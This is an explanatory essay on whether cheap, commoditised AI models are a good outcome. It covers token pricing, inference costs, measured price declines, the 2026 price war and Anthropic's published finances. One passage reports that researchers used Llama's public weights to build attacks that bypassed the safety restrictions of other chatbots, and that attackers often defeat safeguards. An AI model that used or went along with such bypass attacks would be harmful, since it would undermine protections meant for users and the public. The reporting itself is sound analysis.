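# Cheap, small AI models and the race to the bottom: is commoditised AI capability a good outcome?

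## What it means for AI capability to become a commodity

Commoditisation is the process by which rival products become interchangeable, so that sellers compete on price and prices approach the cost of supplying one more unit. Corn and crude oil are the standard examples of commodities. Economists, investors and policy researchers disagree about how far artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming one, and whether that would be good. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) describes commoditised AI as a condition in which no firm can build a better model and keep its lead long enough to profit from it.

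Supporters of commoditisation expect more people to have access to AI and individual companies to have less power over it. Critics expect developers to lose the profits that pay for safety work and dangerous capabilities to become available to everyone.

### Models, tokens and what they cost

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes what should come next. Its abilities depend on the values of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word, and developers usually charge by the million tokens.

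Training sets the model's parameters. In pre-training, the developer spends months adjusting them until the model predicts huge amounts of text well. In post-training, hired experts such as physicians and mathematicians grade the model's answers, and the model then works through millions of practice problems by trial and error. Pre-training a new Claude model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), and post-training adds to that.

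Inference means running the finished model to produce output. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) treats training as a fixed cost, which the developer pays once regardless of how many customers it has, and inference as a marginal cost, which the developer pays again for every batch of tokens.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A small model needs much less computing per token than the frontier models of its day. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, from February 2026, has about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* points out that it runs on a single consumer graphics card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 times as many. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the parameters, run the model and modify it. An open-weight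 model can therefore be very large, and a small model can be closed, meaning that customers send their requests to the developer's computers.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model and can then serve a million tokens for $0.10. Both figures are rounded but realistic. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites an April 2024 remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that models then in development would cost about $1 billion to train. By early 2026, economy models were selling at $0.10 per million tokens, after a 600-fold fall in under six years according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026).

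If this developer has no competitors, it might charge $1.00 per million tokens. Each sale then leaves $0.90 after the cost of serving it, a gross margin of 90%. If a rival with an identical model and the same costs charges $0.90, every customer moves to the rival. The original developer then cuts its price to $0.80, and the two firms keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $0.10, because any price above that still earns something on each sale and any price below it loses money. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

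| Price per million tokens | Gross margin | Tokens to sell before recovering $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 90% | 1.1 quadrillion |
| $0.30 | 67% | 5 quadrillion |
| $0.15 | 33% | 20 quadrillion |
| $0.11 | 9% | 100 quadrillion |
| $0.10 | 0% | no amount is enough |

Growth in demand can make up for a price cut, up to a point. If the price halves from $0.30 to $0.15, the developer has to sell four times as much to recover the same billion. At $0.10, each sale covers only its own cost, so no volume of sales would leave money for the billion already spent, for research or for the next model.

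*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) writes the same condition as an inequality. A supplier trains a model only if

(p − c) × U ≥ F

where p is the price, c the marginal cost, U the usage expected over the model's lifetime (counting later usage for less) and F the cost of training. The awkward implication is that a developer who foresees a price of $0.10 never spends the billion in the first place. Complete commoditisation would cut off the supply of new models unless somebody paid for training for another reason. Some companies do have another reason. Meta gave away its Llama models, as Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain, partly because Meta earns its money from advertising and lost little by it.

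In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was near Bertrand competition, in which firms selling identical products compete on price, and that prices barely covered the cost of inference. On LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, the top four developers were within 25 points of one another and first place had changed hands 21 times in 39 months, according to 心怡 (2026) in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, an article on the Chinese portal ifeng. A model with a 25-point lead wins about 54 votes in 100.

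Votes of that kind show which answers people prefer, though, and a buyer with a long or difficult job may still pay a lot for a better model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that flagship models have not followed the general fall in prices, because models that reason at length carry an average price premium of 31.5 times. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* describes capability as becoming "cheap with a lag", meaning that the price of last year's level falls towards zero while this year's stays high. On this evidence, a capability can fairly be called a commodity only a year or so after it first appears in the best models.

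### Three reasons for a low price

A model can be cheap because it costs little to run, so its seller can charge very little and still have a healthy margin. Dubach puts the small Qwen model at $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bank UBS estimates that Chinese developers often charge 10% to 20% of foreign prices and still keep gross margins of 20% to 40%, according to TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026).

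A model can also be cheap because rivals force its price down. The price then falls faster than the cost, and the margin shrinks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, described this in August 2024 on the 20VC podcast episode *Chips, Models or Applications; Where is the Value in AI* (2024). He said selling access to models was "gonna be like a zero margin business", because there was so much price dumping and some companies were giving models away, though he qualified this by saying margins would be tight "at least now", according to OODA Loop, which carried the remarks. His forecast did badly in at least one case, since Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024 to about +40% in 2025, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026). But the pressure Gomez described has not gone away, and in August 2026 Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals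 gain ground* (2026) reported an 80% cut in the price of one OpenAI model.

Competition can even take prices below cost for a while, so a low price can be a poor guide to what the capability costs to supply. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it charged nothing, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per chat. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an early version of the 2024 paper, call this the usual tactic of technology companies that want users quickly. China had a more extreme episode in May 2024, when the search company Baidu made its main models free. Each request to a model uses electricity and chip time, so the cost of giving it away rises with use. Large companies could afford this because the models drew customers to their cloud businesses, but start-ups could not. 心怡 recounts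 how several of the start-ups that survived later raised their prices.

Finally, a model can be cheap because its weights are free, though whoever runs it still needs chips. Anyone can download Kimi K3, for example, but its size makes it expensive to run, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for it, the same as the standard price of Claude Sonnet. Free weights still make it hard for the original developer to charge much more than the cost of inference, because any company with enough chips can offer the model without having paid to train it.

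Many models are cheap for more than one of these reasons. The distinction still matters for the argument about safety, because a price war reduces a developer's margin, while a fall in running costs need not.

### Two races to the bottom

A race to the bottom is competition in which each firm cuts something because its rivals do. The phrase refers to price cuts in Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, but in writing about AI risk it usually refers to lower safety standards. Vipra and Korinek warned in a 2023 paper that competitive pressure may lead developers to skimp on safety research and rush the development of dangerous capabilities to outdo one another.

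Safety work here covers alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend; testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks; safeguards against misuse; and monitoring of models in use. Developers combine several protections because any one can fail. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update said that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

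Some safety work is a fixed cost, like training. Other parts, such as a filter that checks every request, add to the marginal cost. Much of the benefit of safety work goes to those who are not customers, such as a hospital that escapes a cyberattack. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction, so the price does not reflect it.

The worked example shows how price competition can lower safety standards. Suppose a safety filter costs one cent per million tokens. If only one developer installs it, that developer's cost is $0.11 and its rivals' is $0.10. Customers who don't care about the filter leave, and the developer has to remove it or lose their business. But if the law requires every seller to have the filter, or if customers insist on it, competition still pushes the price down to cost, which is now $0.11, and no developer loses sales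 by keeping the filter.

Alignment research is a harder case because it is a fixed cost, and a price equal to marginal cost leaves no money for it. A law requiring this research wouldn't provide the money. Either some firms would have to leave the market until prices rose, or the money would have to come from elsewhere.

Firms can also cut corners on safety when there is no price war. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) attributes the rush to release models to a belief that the winner will take most of the market, which means firms are motivated by the prospect of large profits rather than the fear of small ones. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* describes large profits as a danger alongside competition, because a few firms earning monopoly profits would have more money to spend on reaching more powerful models sooner.

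### The case for cheap AI and the case against it

Optimists argue that lower prices bring in more users, and Kannegieter expects the larger market to attract new developers who build for more specific needs. With many suppliers, no single company can decide who gets to use AI or on what terms. That matters most to people who expect AI to become very powerful. Korinek and Vipra worry about an "unprecedented accumulation of power" by whoever controls systems that can do any mental work a person can.

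A further argument is that if cheap models are good enough for most jobs, the world relies less on the most powerful and potentially most dangerous ones. Most corporate work does not need the smartest model available, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), which includes one investor's prediction that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. In *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, Mills (2026) sees AI companies shifting their focus from the best and "often most dangerous" models to cost.

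Each step of this argument could be wrong. Someone who buys cheap tokens from a large company can use AI but has no control over it. The remaining 5% of queries could include the most valuable work and the riskiest. Cheaper AI may also raise total use enough that demand for frontier models grows too.

The pessimistic argument has two parts, one about money and one about access. The first is that low prices reduce profit margins, which leaves companies less to spend on safety work that customers mostly don't pay for. This assumes that prices fall because of competition and not just because of lower costs. It also assumes that companies would have spent the lost profits on safety, when they might have given them to shareholders or built a bigger model.

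The argument about access would hold even if every developer were rich. A developer's precautions only restrain people who use that developer's model, as Kannegieter observes, and someone with bad intentions can choose another. Open weights make this worse, because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw a copy on somebody else's computer. Open weights can also weaken other companies' protections. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* cites researchers who used Llama's public weights to develop attacks that also bypassed the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard.

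Both arguments came up in a public dispute in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and said they deter investment in AI so much that the state would end up providing it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, answered that the leading closed developers wanted the government to get rid of their competition. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, distrusts both men, since Ball's employer sells closed models and Sacks reportedly holds nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Financial interests divide the wider industry in a similar way. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted in Big Technology, said lower margins on models are good for every other part of the AI business, from power and chips to software.

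## Why the same capability costs less each year

Commoditisation reduces developers' profits less if their costs fall along with their prices. Engineers have found several ways to cut those costs.

### What it costs to produce a token

To produce one token, a chip multiplies each active parameter (each one the model uses for that token) by another number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so the computing per token is about 2 × active parameters, and

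cost per million tokens ≈ (2 × active parameters × 1,000,000 ÷ operations per second) × price of the chip per second

A model with 30 billion active parameters needs 6 × 10^16 operations to process a million tokens. A chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour would finish them in 150 seconds, for about $0.08. With 300 billion active parameters, the same million tokens would take 1,500 seconds and cost about $0.83.

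Real generation costs more because the chip also has to fetch the parameters from its memory. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip reads all the active parameters again for every token. Suppose each parameter takes one byte and the chip reads 3 trillion bytes a second, a realistic speed for a data-centre chip. It can then read the 30 billion active parameters 100 times a second, so a single user gets 100 tokens a second. A million tokens take 10,000 seconds and cost $5.56. The part of the chip that does the arithmetic is idle for more than 98% of that time.

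Batching removes most of this waste. The chip reads a parameter once and applies it to many users' tokens at once. With about 67 users, reading and computing take equally long, and the cost is back near $0.08. A provider with few customers can't fill its batches, so it pays more per token than a busy competitor with the same chips. Long conversations also limit batch size, because the chip has to keep stored results for each one in memory. SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware, describes operators moving some of this data to slower memory to make room.

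Caching means storing the results of earlier processing for reuse. An AI agent works through a job in many steps and sends the job's whole history with each one, most of it unchanged since the last step. When SemiAnalysis replayed real coding sessions, most of each request came from the cache. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that cached tokens sell for around a tenth of the normal price. If 90% of a request comes from the cache at that discount, the bill for reading it falls by 81%.

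### Getting the same answer from less computing

Cheaper chips help less than one might expect. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that a fixed amount of computing gets 30% cheaper each year, which would cut the $0.08 in the example to about $0.06. Whole systems have improved faster than single chips. According to a summary on the forum SemiWiki, Nvidia's racks of 72 linked Blackwell chips produce 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the previous generation, depending on how fast each user wants the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in its *Data Insights* series in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing was therefore doing about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

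Better training methods can lower the other term in the formula, the number of parameters. New techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model of a given quality by about a factor of three each year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, trained its V3 model with a tenth of the computing used for Llama 3, the next best open model. Cheaper training doesn't by itself make inference cheaper, but a developer can use the same improvements to fit last year's ability into a smaller model, which costs less per token to run.

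Distillation is a direct way of doing this. A developer has a strong model write out solutions with their reasoning, then trains a smaller model to imitate them. If a distilled model with 30 billion active parameters can replace one with 300 billion, the cost in the example drops from $0.83 to $0.08. The smaller model is rarely as good all round. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) describes heavily distilled models as more brittle, and suggests that below some size no amount of distillation will produce a capable general agent.

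A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Much of the network consists of blocks, or "experts", and a small component picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, which reduces the computing 18-fold. The operator still needs enough memory for all 671 billion, and because different users' tokens go to different experts, batching works less well unless the operator spreads the model over many chips, which is where the 72-chip racks are most useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were cheapest at medium and high accuracy, while "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, were cheapest at low accuracy. They suspect that experts stop being useful below a certain size, but warn that the mixture-of-experts models in their sample were newer and may have had other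 advantages.

Quantisation means storing the parameters at lower precision. Cutting 30 billion parameters from 16 bits each to 4 shrinks them from 60 gigabytes to 15. The chip has a quarter as much to read for each token, which matters most when memory is the bottleneck. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out chips, writes that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers can double output again, but only if the chip and software support it and the model still works well with the rounded numbers. These figures don't show whether the compressed model behaves as safely as the original.

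Finally, a model can learn to use fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so Epoch AI estimated that the total cost fell roughly threefold.

### How fast prices have fallen

In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of six benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, matching GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. Trend lines fitted to such prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. The fastest-falling lines covered little more than a year, and a line needed only four data points. Epoch AI left out reasoning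 models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their token counts would have made the comparison misleading.

Gundlach and colleagues dealt with that problem by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used, which gives the cost of running the whole test. They fitted a trend to the models that offered the best performance for their price. For a fixed score, the cost fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and about 12-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software bugs, was also about 5-fold a year, but it was based on so few models that the data are compatible with no decline.

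*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the newest estimate. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the cost of a given score fell 47% per quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives an example of a faster-than-average fall. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 per question. Under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a fall of about 725-fold, compared with roughly 47-fold at the average rate.

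Prices appear to fall far more slowly in Mingdeng Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. The paper estimates that they take 1.10 years to halve for economy models, 1.55 for mid-range models and 3.59 for flagships. The flagship figure means little, because the fitted curve explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices.

| Source | What it follows | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Price per token at a fixed score, without reasoning models | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
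| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole benchmark, at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | List prices within a price band | Economy 1.9-fold, mid-range 1.6-fold, flagship 1.2-fold |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each author holds constant. Du sorts models by price and counts any model above $5 per million input tokens as a flagship. When a model drops below $5, it leaves the group and a better one replaces it at the old price. The half-lives therefore describe what a customer pays for the current product in each class. When Du holds quality constant instead, the cost falls 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or about 6-fold a year, which fits well with Gundlach and colleagues' findings.

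The rate of decline also depends on the level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. New abilities have the most room to get cheaper. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate includes many of these short, steep declines. By February 2026, Epoch AI considered that estimate poor evidence, partly because developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks. The best-supported estimate for a fixed capability is a fall of 5- to 13-fold a year.

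Part of the price decline may come from sellers accepting less profit rather than from lower costs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two using open-weight models, which carry little markup. They estimated that better algorithms cut prices about 3-fold per year and better hardware about 1.4-fold. Dividing the decline for all models by the decline for open-weight ones gives a possible effect of competition of 1.2-fold on GPQA Diamond and 2.5-fold on AIME, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true effect could be zero.

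Du gives competition a larger role and says it began in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5 and DeepSeek launched a model at $0.14. Du also finds that better technology roughly quadrupled productivity that year, but the productivity measure uses price as its input, so it can't distinguish a technical advance from a price war. On the present evidence, lower costs explain most of the decline in prices, although it is still unclear who keeps the savings.

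### The price of a finished task

Customers want finished work, and a cheap token is only one part of its cost:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a cheap model costs $0.50 per million tokens, uses 2 million tokens per attempt at a programming job and succeeds a quarter of the time. Each success costs $4.00. A model that costs $5.00 per million tokens, uses half a million tokens per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs $2.78 per success. The first model costs more per success although its tokens are a tenth of the price, even before paying anyone to find and discard its failures.

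Token counts have risen steeply. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarises a 2026 talk, mentions agents that take 20 to 100 turns per task. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If computing gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much computing, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

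New capabilities tend to be expensive at first because most of the savings come later. Developers can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet, or shorten the reasoning behind an answer that no model can reach. Rivals also need time to catch up. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, cost $15 per million input tokens, and in early 2025 DeepSeek released a rival, R1, at $0.55. Part of the price of a new capability is probably a reward for being first. But Du goes too far in taking the gap as proof that o1's price reflected market power and not cost, since o1 may also have cost more to run.

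### Did more inference buy the recent gains?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most of the benefit of reasoning models comes from spending more on every answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably built on. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on difficult mathematics problems. Ord estimated that the gain would have been only 6 points if it had used no more tokens than the older model. The other 28 points, 82% of the total, came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. The share was 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on AIME. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of each answer, and that added cost doesn't shrink as the number of customers grows.

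In February 2026, Epoch AI replied to a related essay by Ord. It agreed that harder tasks often need long outputs and that the first users pay heavily for them. But it objected that the models in Ord's cost comparison were all state of the art when they came out, so the comparison couldn't show how much the cost of the same ability later fell. Epoch AI estimates that this cost falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI also doubted Ord's estimate that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Ord had read the slopes off an OpenAI chart with no numbers on one axis.

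Data from Gundlach and colleagues support each side on different tests. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress disappears once they hold inference cost constant. On AIME, cost made much less difference, and a model on a $0.10 budget could do about as well as a $1.00 model had done three months earlier. Ord attributed 92% of the gain on AIME to longer reasoning. The two results are compatible because Ord compared two models released a few months apart, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the whole market as the same performance became cheaper.

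Ord then asked, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially* (December 2025), whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of such a task by its length to get an "hourly" rate. At their most economical, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limit of their abilities they cost far more, with o3 reaching $350. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and notes that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates. The method may also overstate costs, because it uses the spending limit for each task, which has to be high enough for the longest jobs a model completes. A typical job may use only a fraction of that limit.

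Costs can also rise simply because AI is doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes attributing a capability gain to inference scaling only if the cost has risen relative to what a person would charge for the same work. By that standard, an agent that does a ten-hour job for ten times the price of a one-hour job has not become more expensive.

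### When a cheaper model is good enough

Once a model meets the quality a task requires, extra ability is worth nothing to the buyer, who can choose on price. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 article by the software company CatalystNeuro, gives the example of reading every scientific paper on a topic, which requires running an adequate model thousands of times. The article puts the cost of a given level of capability at about a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier.

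Cheap models now pass many thresholds that only frontier models could pass in early 2025, at least on benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, scores 75% on GPQA Diamond. According to Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models were usually the cheapest choice for low and middling scores on that exam in November 2025, while closed models mostly held the highest scores. Tabarrok adds that closed developers' own models keep getting cheaper at each level of capability, so a buyer who doesn't need the best model can save money without switching to an open one.

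Long tasks are harder to hand to a cheap model. Suppose one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 99%. Both would be good enough for a single step that requires 90% accuracy. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, the weaker model succeeds 36% of the time and the stronger one 82%. At 100 steps, the figures are 0.6% and 37%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which narrows the gap, but a small difference on a short test can still become a large one on a long task.

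Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of cheap models, because distilled models do disproportionately well on them. A cheap model that matches last year's best model on a benchmark may therefore be a poor substitute for it on real work. Buyers can check by trying models on their own tasks, as Epoch AI did in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models.

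## What the price war of 2026 did to developers' margins

The price war of 2026 started at the cheap end of the market. In April, DeepSeek released V4 Flash, an open-weight model, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, according to Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). OpenAI was still raising prices that month. Its new GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, about double the rate for GPT-5.4, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026).

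OpenAI's next generation, GPT-5.6, came in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. Luna, the smallest, cost $1 for input and $6 for output when OpenAI previewed it in June, according to the blogger Simon Willison. That was 7 times DeepSeek's input price and 21 times its output price. On July 30, in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI announced that Luna would cost 80% less and Terra 20% less. The cuts came three weeks after launch, whereas price cuts often come months after, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Woolf points out that Luna at its old price would have done worse than another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

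In August the cuts reached larger models. Anthropic had launched Claude Sonnet 5 at a temporary price of $2 and $10, and on August 10 it made that price permanent. On August 21 OpenAI cut Sol's input price by a fifth and its output price by a third, until at least November 21, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum.

xAI then released Grok 4.7 on September 21 and promoted it on value for money. The next day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Mills reported that these releases together removed much of Grok's price advantage. A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, because GPT-6 Sol had, in Woolf's judgement, been a dud.

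| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.0028 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
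| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |

The last column matters most for coding agents. Woolf estimates that cached input accounts for 96% to 99% of what they spend on tokens. If $97 of a $100 bill for Opus 5 goes on cached input, the same work costs about $41 with Opus 5.5, although the input and output prices fell only 20%. Anthropic puts the saving at around 40%, which would fit a bill split evenly between cached input and everything else.

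### Why a price cut need not be a margin cut

Suppose a developer charges $1.00 per million tokens and pays $0.50 to serve them. It keeps $0.50, a gross margin of 50%, and pays for research, training and safety work out of that. If it then cuts the price to $0.20, its new margin depends on how far the serving cost has fallen.

| New price | New cost | Gross margin | Left over per million tokens | Volume needed to earn as much as before |
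|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.05 | 75% | $0.15 | 3.3 times |
| $0.20 | $0.10 | 50% | $0.10 | 5 times |
| $0.20 | $0.15 | 25% | $0.05 | 10 times |
| $0.20 | $0.20 | 0% | nothing | no amount is enough |

If the cost falls to $0.10, the gross margin is still 50%, but the developer now keeps $0.10 on each million tokens, down from $0.50. Unless it sells five times as many tokens, it has less money for research than before.

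OpenAI attributed the Luna price cut to efficiency gains. It had used GPT-5.6 to work on its own software, which lowered serving costs by 20% and made token generation more than 15% more efficient, according to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* on the company's forum. If the two gains multiply, the cost of a token fell by about 30%, while Luna's price fell by 80%. For the new price to cover that cost, Luna's gross margin must have been at least 71% before the cut. If it had been 85%, it would now be about 48%.

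OpenAI may have made other savings that it didn't itemise, or set Luna's launch price too high. But the improvements it described are too small to explain the cut, and pressure from DeepSeek is the most likely reason for much of the rest. Anthropic's smaller cut is easier to explain by cost, because the company said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this.

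### How customers responded

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls to a fifth of its original level and the elasticity is 1, sales rise fivefold and revenue stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise only 2.2-fold and revenue drops by more than half. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise 11-fold and revenue more than doubles.

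Optimists about AI revenue often mention the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it in total. If each token needs a fifth of the computing it used to, total computing rises only if people use more than five times as many tokens. If prices fall in proportion to costs, developers' revenue also grows only if usage rises more than fivefold.

Spending has grown so far. Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to many different models, found that the average cost of a token in October was 43.3% of its April level, but total spending had risen, so its customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Mills reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities also found that cheaper tokens are increasing use and that overall spending on AI is rising.

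Neither finding is an estimate of elasticity, because models improved and companies adopted agents during the same months. Woolf thinks spending rose because models are getting better faster than they are getting cheaper. The July cut to Luna's price is closer to an experiment because the model stayed the same. Luna's usage in the weeks before and after the cut would be better evidence than any market-wide total.

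A single developer can also gain far more from a price cut than the industry can. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash became the most used model on OpenRouter, another service that offers many models, after its usage rose 172% in a week. Some of that increase came from people who would otherwise have paid a rival. When every developer cuts prices, they can't all win customers from one another, so only growth in the whole market can make up for the lower prices.

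Some buyers are saving money. Speakers at a September conference said open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were helping businesses control costs while getting as much or more out of AI, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. Morgan Stanley expects cheap Chinese models to raise total demand for computing. That would help the owners of chips and data centres whichever developer won the customers, so the forecast is weak evidence about developers' profits.

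### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, so US law required it to publish its finances in a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing is dated October 26, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter figures.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
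| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blames the loss mainly on two items, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One is $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The other is a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Anthropic's adjusted profit, which excludes that charge and pay in shares, rose from about $2.2 billion to about $2.5 billion but fell as a share of revenue.

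Having to rent extra computers in a hurry is a result of unexpected demand rather than a price war, but price cuts also reduced Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, slightly more than the whole operating loss. If customers had used just as much at the old prices, the adjusted margin would have been about 18%, so price cuts could account for most of its fall. This estimate is an upper limit, since higher prices would have put some customers off.

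Third-quarter results also don't show the full effect, because Opus 5.5 and its lower prices arrived nine days before the quarter ended.

Anthropic's growth also slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to model quality rather than price. He says users disliked several versions of Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that business is slower in summer.

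### What an 85% gross margin leaves out

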